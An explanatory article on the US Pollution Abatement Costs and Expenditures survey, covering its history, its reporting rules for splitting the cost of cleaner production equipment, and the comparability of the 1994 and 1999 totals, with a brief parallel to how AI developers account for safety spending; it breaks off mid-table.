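# Separating pollution abatement spending from production spending in the US PACE survey, and the parallel with AI safety spending

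## What was the PACE survey and what did it ask?

In the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) survey, US manufacturing plants reported how much they had spent on pollution control in a year. The US Census Bureau ran it for most years between 1973 and 1994, and again for 1999 and 2005. In *PACE Survey*, a review for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Ross, Gallaher and colleagues (2004) called the survey the only comprehensive source on actual pollution control costs in the country.

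Suppose one plant buys a scrubber, a device that washes pollutants out of exhaust gas before the gas leaves the chimney. A second plant replaces an old production line with one that emits less of the same pollutant, runs faster and wastes less material. Both plants must report their spending on pollution abatement on the PACE survey form. The first can copy the figure from an invoice. Much of the second plant's money bought production capacity, and its invoice doesn't show how much went to reducing pollution. Developers of artificial intelligence now face the same problem, because they pay for some safety work through separate teams and budgets and do the rest as part of the training and engineering that make a model useful.

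### Who ran the survey and who had to answer

The Census Bureau ran the survey every year from 1973 to 1994 except 1987, then dropped it for budget reasons. *Environmental Protection* (Blodgett 1997), a briefing for Congress, notes that the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, stopped its own yearly estimate of national pollution control spending at the same point, so both series end with 1994.

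EPA then paid to bring the survey back. Three of its economists, Iovanna, Maguire and McGartland (2003), report in *The Pace of PACE at the Environmental Protection Agency* that the agency made an agreement with the Census Bureau in 1998 and collected data for 1999 on a heavily rewritten form. The new version changed what counted as abatement, so the 1999 figures are hard to compare with earlier ones, and Becker and Shadbegian (2007), in *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing*, judged them of limited use. EPA began to redevelop the survey in late 2003, and plants received the redeveloped form, covering their 2005 spending, in 2006.

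No round has followed the 2005 survey, which the Census Bureau's overview page, *Pollution Abatement Costs & Expenditures Survey*, still lists as the last. On its page *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures*, EPA attributes this to limited resources and the expense to both agencies, and says that a further round, if money became available, would start no sooner than 2009. That sentence was still there after EPA last updated the page in February 2025. In 2026, the newest PACE figures describe factories as they were 21 years ago. Researchers can still find the dataset in the federal data catalogue, where the National Science Foundation's entry, *Survey of Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures*, lists EPA as the sponsor.

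The survey collected data by establishment, meaning a single plant at a single address. A company with forty plants might receive several forms, each covering one plant. Spending at corporate headquarters counted only if headquarters had billed the plant for it, and research and development did not count. The 2005 survey covered manufacturing establishments with 20 or more employees, except clothing makers. (The 1999 survey also covered mines and power stations.) *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures: 2005* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2008) reports that about 106,000 establishments met these conditions and that the Bureau drew a sample of 20,378 from them. Larger plants were more likely to be selected.

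Before drawing the sample, the Bureau sent a short screening questionnaire to about 29,000 establishments, because only half of the respondents to the 1999 survey had reported any abatement activity. It then automatically included the plants most likely to have large costs.

Federal law required plants to reply, but the published estimates are based on responses from roughly 75 per cent of the sample. The Census Bureau estimated that the form would take eight hours to complete. Responses were strictly confidential. Only people sworn to protect Census information could see them, and they could use them only for statistics. Even the copy in a plant's own files was immune from legal process. The published tables omit any figure that would expose an individual company, and economists who want plant-level data have to work inside the Bureau's research centres.

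### What the figures were for

EPA was the largest user of PACE data. It took manufacturers' spending from the survey for its retrospective study of the Clean Air Act from 1970 to 1990, and it used the data to check its engineers' calculations for individual rules. The White House budget office has to report to Congress on the costs and benefits of federal regulation, and Iovanna and colleagues describe PACE data as the cornerstone of the environmental cost estimates in those reports. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used the survey to analyse investment and productivity, according to the Census Bureau's page for respondents, *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures Survey* (2007). Academic economists used the returns to study whether environmental costs move factories to other states, reduce employment or hurt exports.

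Nothing replaced the PACE data when they stopped. A Federal Register notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2005), announced the survey's revival for 2005 and gave as a reason that EPA had lacked the information to monitor the effects of its programmes.

The PACE survey never separated spending required by regulation from voluntary spending, or federal requirements from state and local ones. A PACE total is therefore an estimate of what plants spent on abatement for any reason, not of the cost of federal regulation alone.

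### What plants had to report

The form divided costs into capital expenditure and operating costs. Capital expenditure is spending on lasting equipment and structures, including installation and start-up. Operating costs are yearly running costs: wages and benefits, energy, materials and supplies, contractors and other purchased services, and depreciation, which is the part of an asset's cost that the plant writes off that year. For example, a plant would report a new wastewater clarifier as capital expenditure and the electricity and chemicals it uses as operating costs.

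Adding the survey's totals for capital spending and operating costs can count the same equipment twice, because a scrubber's purchase price is part of capital spending and its annual depreciation is part of operating costs. Iovanna and colleagues point to an EPA assessment of the Clean Water Act that counted some costs twice in this way. The 1999 form left depreciation out, and the 2005 form restored it.

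Plants also divided both totals by medium, meaning whether the pollution would have gone into air, water or solid waste. Sulphur dioxide from a boiler is an air emission, contaminated process water is a water discharge, and boiler ash is solid waste. In an example from the guidelines sent out with the 2005 form, a plant spends $6.5 million on an electrostatic precipitator (a device that uses an electric charge to remove dust from exhaust gas), $125,000 on a sulphur dioxide monitor, $60,000 on two aerators for its wastewater lagoon and $220,000 on an excavator to dredge its ash pond. The plant reports 96 per cent of this spending under air, 1 per cent under water and 3 per cent under solid waste.

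Finally, the 2005 form sorted abatement into four activities:

- **Treatment or capture** removes pollutants after production has generated them. The precipitator is an example.
- **Recycling** processes waste for another use once production is over, as when a plant buys a baler so that a recycler will take its used cardboard. It counted only if the plant did it for environmental reasons and not for profit.
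- **Disposal** is the final placement or destruction of waste, such as paying a contractor to run a landfill on the site.
- **Pollution prevention** reduces the amount of pollution that production generates in the first place. A plant might fit burners that form less nitrogen oxide, or buy a cleaner and dearer raw material.

The survey recorded some items separately from these totals. Permits and fees, the clean-up of contaminated ground, and product redesign each had their own line. Product redesign meant changes that reduce pollution by the customer. For example, a refinery that alters its process to make low-sulphur diesel cuts emissions from lorries but not from its own chimneys. Plants also listed cost offsets separately and were not to subtract them from their costs. A cost offset is money saved or earned as a result of abatement, such as the value of chemicals that a closed water system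 recovers.

For projects that served both production and the environment, plants could report only the incremental cost under the guidelines. This is actual spending minus a baseline, the cost of what the plant would have bought or done without environmental concerns. Under a primary-purpose rule, a project also counted only if environmental protection was the main reason for it.

Earlier forms differed in content as well as wording. Starting in 1973, plants also reported the weight of some of the pollutants they had removed, so readers could compare the tons removed with the dollars spent. The Census Bureau dropped those questions in 1986, which made it harder to link costs with benefits, according to Ross and colleagues.

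### End-of-pipe control and integrated process change

The scrubber in the opening example is an end-of-pipe control (called "end-of-line" on the older forms), meaning equipment that captures or treats pollution after production has generated it. The cleaner production line is an integrated process change, which alters the production process so that it generates less pollution. This was called "production process enhancement" on the 1992 to 1994 forms, and from 1999 it fell under pollution prevention.

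End-of-pipe equipment is easy to cost because it usually stands alone and serves one purpose. A plant without environmental concerns would not own a scrubber, so the scrubber's whole price counts as abatement spending. Iovanna and colleagues call such costs "visible" because accounting ledgers often list them under an environmental heading, and managers remember them even when they are not listed that way. The costs of integrated changes are "hidden" in the accounts for materials, energy or general operations. To extract them, a plant has to estimate what the dirtier alternative it never bought would have cost.

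Even end-of-pipe costs depend on a plant's bookkeeping. If nobody meters the fans on a dust filter separately, the electricity figure is an estimate, and the 2005 guidelines show plants how to calculate it from the horsepower of the motors. That calculation has a definite answer, unlike the question of what a firm would have bought in a world without environmental concerns. By 2003, EPA's economists saw industry moving steadily from end-of-pipe technology to the kind that raises this question.

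### The results for 2005

Manufacturers reported spending $5.9 billion on capital for abatement in 2005 and $20.7 billion on operating costs. The capital spending was 4.6 per cent of all new capital spending in manufacturing ($128.3 billion). The operating costs were 0.44 per cent of the value of shipments ($4.7 trillion), which is roughly the sector's revenue. These percentages are calculated from the Census Bureau's published tables, which divide the abatement spending by activity.

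| Activity | Capital expenditure ($ million) | Share | Operating costs ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment or capture | 3,112.7 | 52.7% | 10,762.8 | 52.1% |
| Recycling | 372.6 | 6.3% | 1,748.3 | 8.5% |
| Disposal | 318.3 | 5.4% | 4,567.0 | 22.1% |
| Prevention | 2,104.2 | 35.6% | 3,599.4 | 17.4% |
| Total | 5,907.8 | 100% | 20,677.6 | 100% |

Spending had fallen since the last of the old annual surveys, in 1994. EPA puts that year's capital expenditure at $10.0 billion and operating costs at $24.7 billion, both in 2005 dollars. Operating costs probably fell somewhat more than the reported figures show, because the 2005 form counted employee benefits as labour costs and the earlier forms did not.

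Prevention accounted for more than a third of capital spending and about a sixth of operating costs. Part of the gap arises because disposal adds to operating costs but hardly at all to capital spending. Without disposal, prevention's shares are 38 per cent of capital spending and 22 per cent of operating costs. The nature of the operating costs probably also contributes to the gap, since a scrubber's power and labour are clearly abatement costs, while those of a cleaner production line look like the costs of any other line.

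Two industries, chemicals and petroleum and coal products, accounted for 63 per cent of all prevention capital. Prevention was 45 per cent of abatement capital in petroleum and coal products, compared with 13 per cent in primary metals. Without petroleum and chemicals, the share for manufacturing drops to 27 per cent.

None of these shares is an exact measure of integrated process change. Prevention on the 2005 form also covered leak detection programmes, which can have their own staff and instruments and are about as easy to cost as a scrubber. Plants ticked boxes to show which types of prevention their figure included, but they gave no dollar amount for each type, so nobody can subtract the leak programmes. For operating costs, plants reported the percentage of the total that went to each activity, not a dollar amount for prevention. Where a plant gave a total but no breakdown, the Census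 Bureau filled in the breakdown from industry averages.

The Bureau put the relative standard error at only 3 per cent for the capital total and 2 per cent for operating costs. These figures cover the error from surveying a sample of plants, but not the inconsistency that may have arisen if thousands of plant managers drew the line between production and abatement spending in different places.

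## How was a plant told to split the cost of cleaner production equipment?

The Census Bureau told plant managers how to report the cost of production equipment that also reduces pollution. It changed those instructions in 1992, 1999 and 2005, so a plant might count none, part or all of the same purchase's price as abatement spending, depending on the year.

Suppose a plant buys a production line for $10.0 million. The same line without its low-emission features would have cost $8.8 million, so the features add $1.2 million, or 12 per cent of the price. A neighbouring plant buys the plain $8.8 million line and fits a $1.2 million scrubber to the chimney. Both plants spend $10.0 million and cut their emissions by the same amount. The neighbour reports $1.2 million for its scrubber under each of the rules below, but the amount the first plant reports depends on the rule.

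How plants split the cost affected a lot of reported spending. *A Change of PACE* (Becker and Shadbegian, 2004) compares the 1994 survey with the 1999 one. Its 1994 figures show capital spending of about $3.1 billion on integrated process changes (including monitoring equipment) and $4.4 billion on end-of-pipe equipment. For air pollution alone, the two amounts were nearly equal.

### Subtracting the line the plant did not buy

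From the survey's earliest days, the Census Bureau told plants to report only the incremental cost of the pollution features. The baseline was "what you would have spent without the pollution abatement features built-in". For the $10.0 million line, this rule gives

$10.0 million − $8.8 million = $1.2 million.

The main argument for the rule is that it treats the two plants in the example alike. They spent the same amount and achieved the same reduction, and each reports $1.2 million. If a whole industry moves from scrubbers to cleaner lines at equal cost, its reported abatement spending doesn't change. Motives don't affect the figure either, so a manager who bought the line for its speed reports the same $1.2 million as one who bought it for its low emissions.

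The rule also assigns shared costs to production. The line's frame, motors and controls serve both production and the environment, but the plant reports only the added cost of the environmental features on the PACE form. This is the right way to measure how much less the plant would have spent without those features, which is roughly what a regulator wants to know.

Plants applied the same subtraction to running costs. In the 1994 instructions, the Bureau asked for the extra cost of cleaner fuels and materials, meaning the price of the cleaner input minus the price of the dirtier alternative. A plant that burned 50,000 tons of low-sulphur coal a year, at $4 a ton more than the high-sulphur grade, would report $200,000. The rule works well here because both grades are sold, so the manager can look up the current price of each.

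Production lines are harder because the $1.2 million also has to be purely environmental, and often it isn't. For example, an enclosed coating booth keeps solvent fumes away from both the neighbours and the workers. The Bureau's 1992 instructions listed employee safety and energy conservation among the purposes that a plant had to separate from abatement, and in 2005 the Bureau excluded spending on workers' health and safety altogether. A plant with such a booth therefore had to split the cost of the booth's features between abatement and worker safety, which it couldn't do by subtracting the price of a plain line.

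### When nobody sells the dirtier line

As long as equipment makers sell the line both with and without its low-emission features, the manager can find the $8.8 million baseline by asking for a quote on each version. Becker and Shadbegian presume that subtracting the baseline became harder over the years, as equipment without such features became rarer.

Once the plain line is no longer sold, the manager can adjust its last known price for inflation or ask an engineer to estimate the cost of the features one by one. These methods can give very different answers because the increment is a small difference between two large numbers. If the manager overestimates the price of the plain line by 5 per cent, at $9.24 million, the increment falls from $1.2 million to $0.76 million, which is 37 per cent too low. An overestimate of 14 per cent reduces it to about zero. For the neighbour with the scrubber,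 a 5 per cent error in the $1.2 million price is only $60,000.

Even with better estimates, incremental cost can also leave out some of what manufacturers pay for environmental protection. Suppose that every maker now sells only the low-emission line. A plant with no environmental concerns would buy it too, so the surveyed plant's actual spending equals its baseline and its incremental cost is zero. Yet manufacturers are still paying for low-emission features in every line they buy. Zero is the correct figure for what the plant's own environmental concerns cost it in the current market, but not for what environmental protection has cost manufacturing as a whole, and EPA used the survey mostly for broader questions of this kind.

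The amount a plant reported could depend on how the instruction was worded. The early instruction had the manager imagine the same line without its pollution features, so the answer remained $1.2 million even after the plain line had disappeared from the market, although the manager then had to price a machine that nobody made. EPA later engaged the research institute RTI International to redevelop the survey. RTI tested draft guidelines on 18 plants and reprinted them in its final report, *Redesign of the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) Survey* (Gallaher, Murray and colleagues, 2006). The draft defined incremental costs as those beyond what the plant would have incurred "in the absence of environmental concerns". If no plain line was on the market, a manager who took this literally would report nothing, because the plant would have bought the same line anyway.

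The two baselines can differ even while the plain line is still on sale, because without environmental concerns the plant might not have bought that model. If it would have chosen a different process costing $7.5 million, the increment is $2.5 million. If it would have kept its old line for another five years, the increment is most of the $10.0 million, at least for that year. Gallaher and colleagues list the difficulty of finding the right baseline among the complaints that academic users had been making about the survey since the mid-1990s.

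### The whole project or nothing

In 1992 the Census Bureau added special instructions for plants that could not estimate the incremental cost. These plants had to decide whether environmental protection was the primary purpose of the project, then report the entire cost if it was and none of it otherwise. Plants that could make the estimate still followed the incremental-cost rule.

For the $10.0 million line, this fallback gives either $10.0 million or zero, so the plant cannot report the correct figure of $1.2 million. A plant that reported the cost of a whole project also had to say so in the remarks section of the form. Without that note, nobody could have distinguished a $10.0 million line from a much larger project with $10.0 million of pollution features.

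The fallback is practical because a manager who cannot estimate the price of a hypothetical machine can often say why the company bought the real one, and the investment proposal may record the reason. The alternative was to let each plant make up its own percentage. Becker and Shadbegian took no position on whether the concept was sound, but they credited the Bureau with being fairly explicit, because respondents could at least tell what to do.

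The fallback rule's worst fault was that it left out some spending that regulation had plainly caused, though EPA wanted the survey partly to learn what its regulations cost. The Bureau cautioned that if a company replaced a line to make production more efficient, and added pollution features because the law required them, it should report nothing, since efficiency was still the main purpose of the project. Suppose the first plant in the example bought its line for speed, and its air permit required the $1.2 million of low-emission features. It would report zero, while its neighbour, under the same permit, would report $1.2 million for its scrubber.

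The caution did prevent a larger error in the other direction. Without it, a plant might have reasoned that the law required part of the project and reported all $10.0 million, overstating its $1.2 million abatement cost by $8.8 million. Reporting zero understates that cost by $1.2 million, but a rule that allows only these two answers doesn't measure what the plant spent on abatement.

Could the errors cancel out across many plants? Suppose that 100 plants each buy the $10.0 million line and none can make the split. Together they spend $1,000 million, of which $120 million pays for pollution features. The total under the fallback depends only on how many of them declare an environmental purpose:

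| Plants declaring an environmental purpose | Reported total | Compared with the true $120 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | nothing recorded |
| 5 | $50 million | 42% |
| 12 | $120 million | correct |
| 30 | $300 million | 2.5 times too high |
| 100 | $1,000 million | 8.3 times too high |

If *s* is the share of spending that pays for abatement and *p* is the share that plants declare environmental, the fallback gives *p*/*s* times the true total, which is right only when *p* equals *s*, here 12 per cent. Nothing makes the two shares equal, because *s* depends on engineering and prices, while *p* depends on why companies invest. If every company gave emissions a 12 per cent weight in its decision, none would call the environment its primary purpose, and the reported total would be zero. If a new regulation forced all 100 companies to replace their lines early, all might call the environment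 their primary purpose, and the reported total would then be $1,000 million.

Even at 12 per cent, where the total is right, all 100 individual reports are wrong. Twelve plants report more than eight times their abatement cost and 88 report none. These errors matter to economists who use individual plants' reports, for instance to test whether plants with higher abatement costs are less productive.

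The fallback also made the figures depend on what price records a plant had. If two plants bought the same production line for the same reasons, the one with an itemised quotation from the maker would report $1.2 million under the incremental-cost rule. The other, with only a single price, would use the fallback and report either $10.0 million or zero.

### The "integrated process" of 1999

The rewritten form for 1999 had a separate question on pollution prevention, but Becker and Shadbegian found little guidance in the instructions for it. The closest thing to a rule was in the definitions earlier in the booklet, where the Census Bureau acknowledged that production and pollution prevention can happen jointly in an "integrated process". A plant could count spending on such a process as prevention only if it had chosen the process primarily for environmental protection. The Bureau explained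 that this meant the plant would otherwise have chosen a different process.

The definition reasonably aims to stop companies from reporting routine modernisation as environmental spending, since almost any new production line is somewhat cleaner than the one it replaces. Asking what the plant would otherwise have chosen is also more concrete than asking why it bought the equipment.

But the definition establishes only whether a project counts, not how much of its cost to report. A plant that chose the $10.0 million line for its low emissions could report $1.2 million if it thought the old incremental-cost rule still applied, or $10.0 million if it thought the whole process qualified. Becker and Shadbegian considered the wording compatible with the earlier instructions but also open to other readings, and warned that this could make the 1999 capital figures hard to compare with those for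 1994.

In one sentence of the booklet, the Bureau also combined two tests that can give different answers, so a conscientious manager could defend either. Suppose that the $1.2 million of features save $1.0 million in labour over the life of the line, and that the company values the lower emissions at $0.4 million. The combined benefit of $1.4 million justifies the purchase, but the labour savings alone do not cover the extra cost, so without the environmental benefit the company would have bought the plain line. The features therefore count as abatement spending under the test of what the plant would otherwise have chosen, but not under the test of primary purpose, because saving labour was the larger reason for buying them.

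The 1999 instructions also lacked the guidance on cleaner fuels and materials, so a plant that paid $4 a ton extra for low-sulphur coal was not clearly told to report the extra cost. Reported prevention spending fell steeply in 1999, and these gaps may be one reason.

### Two conditions at once in 2005

*Redesign of the 2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditure Survey* (Gallaher, Morgan and Shadbegian, 2008) reports that plants the redevelopment team visited in 2004 were confused about projects that had an environmental component but were not undertaken only for environmental reasons. Routine equipment upgrades were a common example, since they often save energy and so reduce pollution. The team therefore told plants explicitly to report the incremental cost, not the total cost of the project.

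The survey's guidelines did not apply this consistently at first. In one example from the draft that RTI tested, a plant installs a new technology that releases less air pollution per ton of product but uses slightly more electricity and labour than the conventional technology. The plant was to report only the extra electricity and labour as operating costs, but its capital cost was to be the cost of buying and installing the technology, with no mention of subtracting the price of the conventional version. Another example, about a closed-loop system that recovers chemicals, limited the plant to "the pollution abatement portion" of the capital cost. A manager with the $10.0 million line could have reported $10.0 million by following the first example or $1.2 million by following the second.

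The final form removed the discrepancy. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2005 Survey of Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE)* (2006) asked for only the incremental cost, not the full price, of process upgrades and modifications "for which the primary purpose is pollution abatement". A plant now had to apply this purpose test first, then calculate the incremental cost of the projects that passed.

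The accompanying booklet, *2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) Survey Guidelines* (2006), describes three situations that call for a split. Abatement equipment may be part of a larger investment project, or abatement technology may be built into production equipment, as in the $10.0 million line. The costs of running abatement equipment may also be included in a larger cost centre, the accounting unit to which a plant charges its spending. In each situation, the plant was to report actual costs if it had them and otherwise estimate the environmental part from accounting records or engineering calculations. The cost estimates in an equipment vendor's investment proposal could also help. The general instructions no longer included the 1992 fallback, so a plant that did not track abatement capital separately had to estimate the abatement portion and could not report the whole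 project instead.

Requiring both conditions is useful because the purpose test excludes modernisation the company would have done anyway, and the subtraction excludes the production part of a genuine environmental project. With the subtraction, a plant that spends $10.0 million on a project with $1.2 million of pollution features cannot report the full $10.0 million.

The weakness of the strict 2005 rule is that each condition can only reduce what a plant reports. Suppose that 30 of the 100 plants with identical lines bought theirs mainly for environmental reasons. Those 30 report $1.2 million each, or $36 million in all, and the other 70 report nothing, although the true cost of the features is still $120 million. In the earlier notation, the plants report *p* times the true total, so the result is correct only if every plant has an environmental purpose. The fallback could overstate or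 understate the cost, whereas the strict rule can only understate it, provided that plants estimate their increments correctly.

The Bureau seems to have seen the danger, because the guidelines contain an exception. They tell plants to leave out investments that would raise profits or efficiency anyway, but to report any portion of an investment that they can specifically identify as pollution abatement. This reverses the 1992 caution. A plant that bought its line for speed, but can point to $1.2 million of low-emission features on the invoice, now reports $1.2 million. If all 70 of the remaining plants could do so, the total would return to $120 million.

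It is unclear how many plants applied the exception. It comes at the end of a paragraph that begins by limiting the survey to spending whose primary purpose is abatement. The booklet's list of frequently asked questions and the form both repeat this limit without the exception, so managers who relied on the form alone would have reported zero. The word "specifically" also brings back the problem of 1992, since a plant may be unable to identify the features if its invoice gives a single price instead of itemising them.

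For the four sets of instructions, the example comes out as follows. The low-emission features cost $1.2 million in every case.

| Instruction | $10.0 million line bought mainly for the environment | $10.0 million line bought mainly for efficiency | $1.2 million scrubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental-cost rule, from the earliest surveys | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 1992 fallback, if the plant cannot make the split | $10.0 million | $0 | $1.2 million |
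| 1999 definition of an integrated process | $1.2 million or $10.0 million | $0 | $1.2 million |
| 2005 form and guidelines | $1.2 million | $0, or $1.2 million if the plant can identify the features | $1.2 million |

Gallaher, Morgan and Shadbegian report that these rules have led researchers to disagree. Some hold that the survey understates the cost of prevention, because plants leave out projects that include some abatement but have another main purpose. Others hold that it overstates the cost, because many prevention projects that pass the test also make production more efficient and so recover part of what was spent. Both can be true, because they concern different projects. The first complaint is about the column for lines bought mainly for efficiency, and the second is about changes that earn money, which none of the instructions handled neatly.

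### Changes that pay for themselves

In the pretest, RTI gave plants a short quiz on the definitions. One question described a unit that captures hazardous waste. It costs $10,000 to buy and almost nothing to run. Recycling the captured waste brings in $5,000 a year, so the unit recovers its price in two years and brings in $50,000 over its ten-year life. Because the company bought the unit to increase profits, the primary-purpose rule means the plant reports none of its cost as abatement spending.

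If a second company buys the same unit for environmental reasons, it reports $10,000 of capital expenditure and, separately, a $5,000 cost offset each year. Both companies have the same equipment, cash flows and reduction in waste, but the survey records a cost only for the second, because its motive was environmental.

There is a sound argument for leaving out the first company's unit. If the company would have bought it without any environmental concern, its baseline already includes the $10,000, so the incremental cost of pollution control is zero. The primary-purpose rule and the incremental-cost rule agree in this case, provided that the baseline is the plant without environmental concerns. If the baseline is instead the same plant without the unit, the increment is $10,000 whatever the motive. The purpose test is therefore a rough substitute for determining what the company would have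 done without environmental concerns, which is harder. It works best for projects that are clearly profitable or clearly unprofitable.

The rule works less well when cleaner features save money but not enough to justify their purchase. Suppose the features on the $10.0 million line cost $1.2 million and save $300,000 a year in solvent. They pay for themselves in four years, but the company approves only investments that pay back within three, so it would not have bought them for the savings alone. It bought them because they also served an environmental purpose, so the plant properly reports the $1.2 million as abatement spending. Over ten years, though, the features save $3.0 million, which leaves the company $1.8 million better off before allowing for interest. Plants in the pretest had the same difficulty with real equipment, particularly when headquarters had made the decision and nobody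 at the plant knew the reason.

The 2005 form recorded offsets separately from costs, so a reader can see both amounts, at least in the totals. In 1994, plants reported about $1.7 billion of offsets. The 1999 form had no question on offsets, so a reader can't tell from that year's data whether a project paid for itself or earned nothing back.

The purpose test also applied to the offsets line, where plants could enter savings only from activities they had undertaken primarily for abatement. The Census Bureau told them to leave out gains from energy efficiency and from recycling that would have been profitable anyway. In its draft guidelines, RTI applied the same reasoning to materials. A plant that switched to a cleaner raw material reported the price difference as a prevention cost if the new material was more expensive, and left the change off the form if it was cheaper.

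## What happened to the totals when the definition of abatement changed?

Manufacturers' reported operating costs for pollution abatement seem to halve between the 1994 and 1999 surveys, from $20.7 billion to $10.2 billion. Much of that drop comes from a changed definition. In 1994 the Census Bureau counted nearly everything a plant did about its pollution as abatement, but in 1999 it counted only treatment and moved the rest to other questions. Becker and Shadbegian regrouped the figures so that both years covered the same activities. They still found that spending had fallen by 27 per cent relative to manufacturing output, and they thought faults in the 1999 survey were a more likely cause than a real decline.

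### What counted as abatement in each year

Suppose a plant spends $500,000 a year on running a scrubber, $200,000 on sending waste to a landfill and $150,000 on emissions tests and an environmental manager. It also records $150,000 a year of depreciation on the scrubber. The plant would have reported abatement operating costs of $1.0 million in 1994, but $500,000 on the line with the same name on the 1999 form.

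| Type of spending | 1994 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of pollution after production | Abatement | Abatement |
| Disposal and recycling | Abatement | Separate question |
| Prevention | Abatement, with capital and operating costs apart | Separate question, with capital and operating costs combined |
| Monitoring, testing and administration | Abatement | Separate questions, with capital and operating costs combined |
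| Permits | Operating costs | Separate question on payments |
| Depreciation | Operating costs | Not collected |

The 1999 instructions, reprinted in *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures: 1999* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2002), define "pollution abatement" twice, in consecutive paragraphs. The first definition includes prevention, recycling and disposal. The second covers only removing pollutants after they are created. A respondent who read only the first paragraph could have entered a plant's prevention spending under treatment, which would make prevention look smaller without changing the total.

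The published totals for "all industries" are not directly comparable either, because the term meant manufacturing in the 1994 report but also included mines and power stations in 1999. For that wider group, the Census Bureau reported abatement operating costs of $11.9 billion in its summary. EPA reported $16.8 billion in its news release on the same survey because it added disposal and recycling. Neither figure includes the $2.8 billion that plants reported for prevention.

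### End-of-pipe and integrated capital in 1994

The 1994 form listed the two kinds of capital spending on separate lines, so its figures show how much of the total depended on plants' ability to split joint costs.

| Medium | End-of-pipe ($ million) | Integrated ($ million) | Integrated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 2,228.1 | 2,082.6 | 48% |
| Water | 1,698.4 | 730.5 | 30% |
| Solid waste | 521.5 | 317.0 | 38% |
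| Total | 4,448.0 | 3,130.1 | 41% |

About 41 per cent of abatement capital went into process changes, recycling equipment and monitoring equipment, which the 1994 form grouped together. *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures: 1994* (U.S. Census Bureau, 1996) reports that plants the Bureau had telephoned and interviewed often found it hard to estimate the incremental cost, on which this figure depends, and that the Bureau did not know the net effect on the data.

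Refineries probably explain much of the high share for air. Makers of petroleum and coal products accounted for 46 per cent of capital spending on air pollution abatement in 1994, and their figure included equipment for making the cleaner fuels that the Clean Air Act required. The Census Bureau said it was generally impossible to separate this spending from the cost of reducing the refineries' own emissions.

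### Making the two years comparable

End-of-pipe capital spending was the easiest item to match between the 1994 and 1999 surveys. For 1999, Becker and Shadbegian started with the $4,210.2 million that manufacturers spent on equipment to treat air, water and solid waste pollution. They added $153.2 million for disposal, which the 1994 form counted as end-of-pipe. Using confidential plant-level data, they subtracted $91.1 million spent by plants with fewer than 20 employees and $2.9 million spent by industries outside the earlier survey. That left $4,269.4 million. The comparable 1994 figure was $4,444.4 million, after they removed a few industries, such as newspaper publishing, that no longer counted as manufacturing in 1999.

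End-of-pipe capital spending fell by 3.9 per cent in dollars, or by 11.9 per cent after adjusting for a 9 per cent rise in prices. Manufacturing had also grown, so Becker and Shadbegian divided the spending by value added, which is roughly the value of a plant's output minus the cost of the materials and energy it bought. Measured this way, spending fell by 25.9 per cent, from $3.16 to $2.34 per $1,000 of value added. The fall was 20.9 per cent for air, 29.8 for water and 32.4 for solid waste.

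They could not compare operating costs separately, because the 1999 form merged capital and operating costs for prevention, monitoring and administration. So they compared a broader total that included all operating costs and all capital costs except end-of-pipe ones. The table groups their adjustments.

| Item ($ million) | 1994 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs published as abatement of air, water and solid waste pollution | 18,772.0 | 10,073.7 |
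| Disposal and recycling operating costs | included above | 4,314.3 |
| Monitoring, testing and administration | included above and below | 1,667.0 |
| Permits and fees | included above | 707.0 |
| Integrated capital (1994); prevention spending and recycling capital (1999) | 3,130.1 | 2,222.0 |
| Storage tanks, site clean-up and pollution crossing several media | 1,880.3 | 1,243.4 |
| Depreciation | −2,952.0 | not collected |
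| Small plants and industries outside the common scope | −76.2 | −684.2 |
| Comparable total | 20,754.2 | 19,543.2 |

Some of these entries are approximate. The 1994 form did not cover depreciation on storage tanks and clean-up equipment, so Becker and Shadbegian estimated it from the ratio of depreciation to capital spending elsewhere in the survey. The 1999 figure for permits is somewhat too high because it includes some taxes and fees that plants were not supposed to report in 1994, and this makes the fall look smaller.

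The comparable total fell 27.3 per cent, from $14.76 to $10.73 per $1,000 of value added. On the same basis, all spending, including end-of-pipe capital, fell 27.1 per cent, from $17.92 to $13.07. The version Becker and Shadbegian (2005) published in the *Journal of Economic and Social Measurement* also gives a fall of 27 per cent.

Before inflation is taken into account, the adjusted totals fell by 5.5 per cent, from $25.2 billion to $23.8 billion. Allowing for inflation makes the fall about 13 per cent, and allowing for the growth of manufacturing as well makes it 27 per cent. About half of the 27 per cent fall therefore depends on the assumption that abatement spending would normally keep pace with output.

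### How far integrated capital fell

Nobody can calculate integrated capital for 1999, because plants reported one sum for everything they spent on prevention. Becker and Shadbegian instead worked out the largest amount it could reasonably have been. They assumed that the whole $2,101.9 million reported for prevention was capital, and so was the whole $507.6 million for monitoring and testing. They also assumed that all of it concerned air, water and solid waste, that small plants had contributed nothing, and that the changes in industrial coverage made little difference. With $120.1 million of recycling capital, this gives

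$2,101.9 million + $507.6 million + $120.1 million = $2,729.6 million.

That is $1.50 per $1,000 of value added, compared with $2.23 in 1994. Integrated capital therefore fell by at least 32.7 per cent, on assumptions that Becker and Shadbegian called "ridiculously generous". The fall was probably much larger. In 2005, when plants again reported the two separately, capital was about 37 per cent of prevention spending. If the same share held in 1999, integrated capital fell by more than 60 per cent.

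Becker and Shadbegian also made the opposite assumption, that all the merged spending was operating costs, and found that operating costs fell by at least 14 per cent. At least one of the two falls must have been larger than its minimum estimate, because the same $2.1 billion of prevention spending cannot be both entirely capital and entirely operating costs.

Integrated capital fell, although they had expected it to rise because they were sure that prevention, recycling and monitoring had become more common in the 1990s. One possibility they raised is that companies were making these changes mainly for efficiency, in which case the primary-purpose rule would have kept the spending off the form.

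### Refineries fell and steel mills rose

Becker and Shadbegian repeated the exercise for four heavily polluting industries whose boundaries had hardly changed under the new industrial classification.

| Industry | 1994, per $1,000 of value added | 1999, per $1,000 of value added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum refineries | $218.24 | $86.79 | −60.2% |
| Plastic materials and resins | $55.48 | $46.70 | −15.8% |
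| Steel mills | $57.53 | $64.00 | +11.2% |
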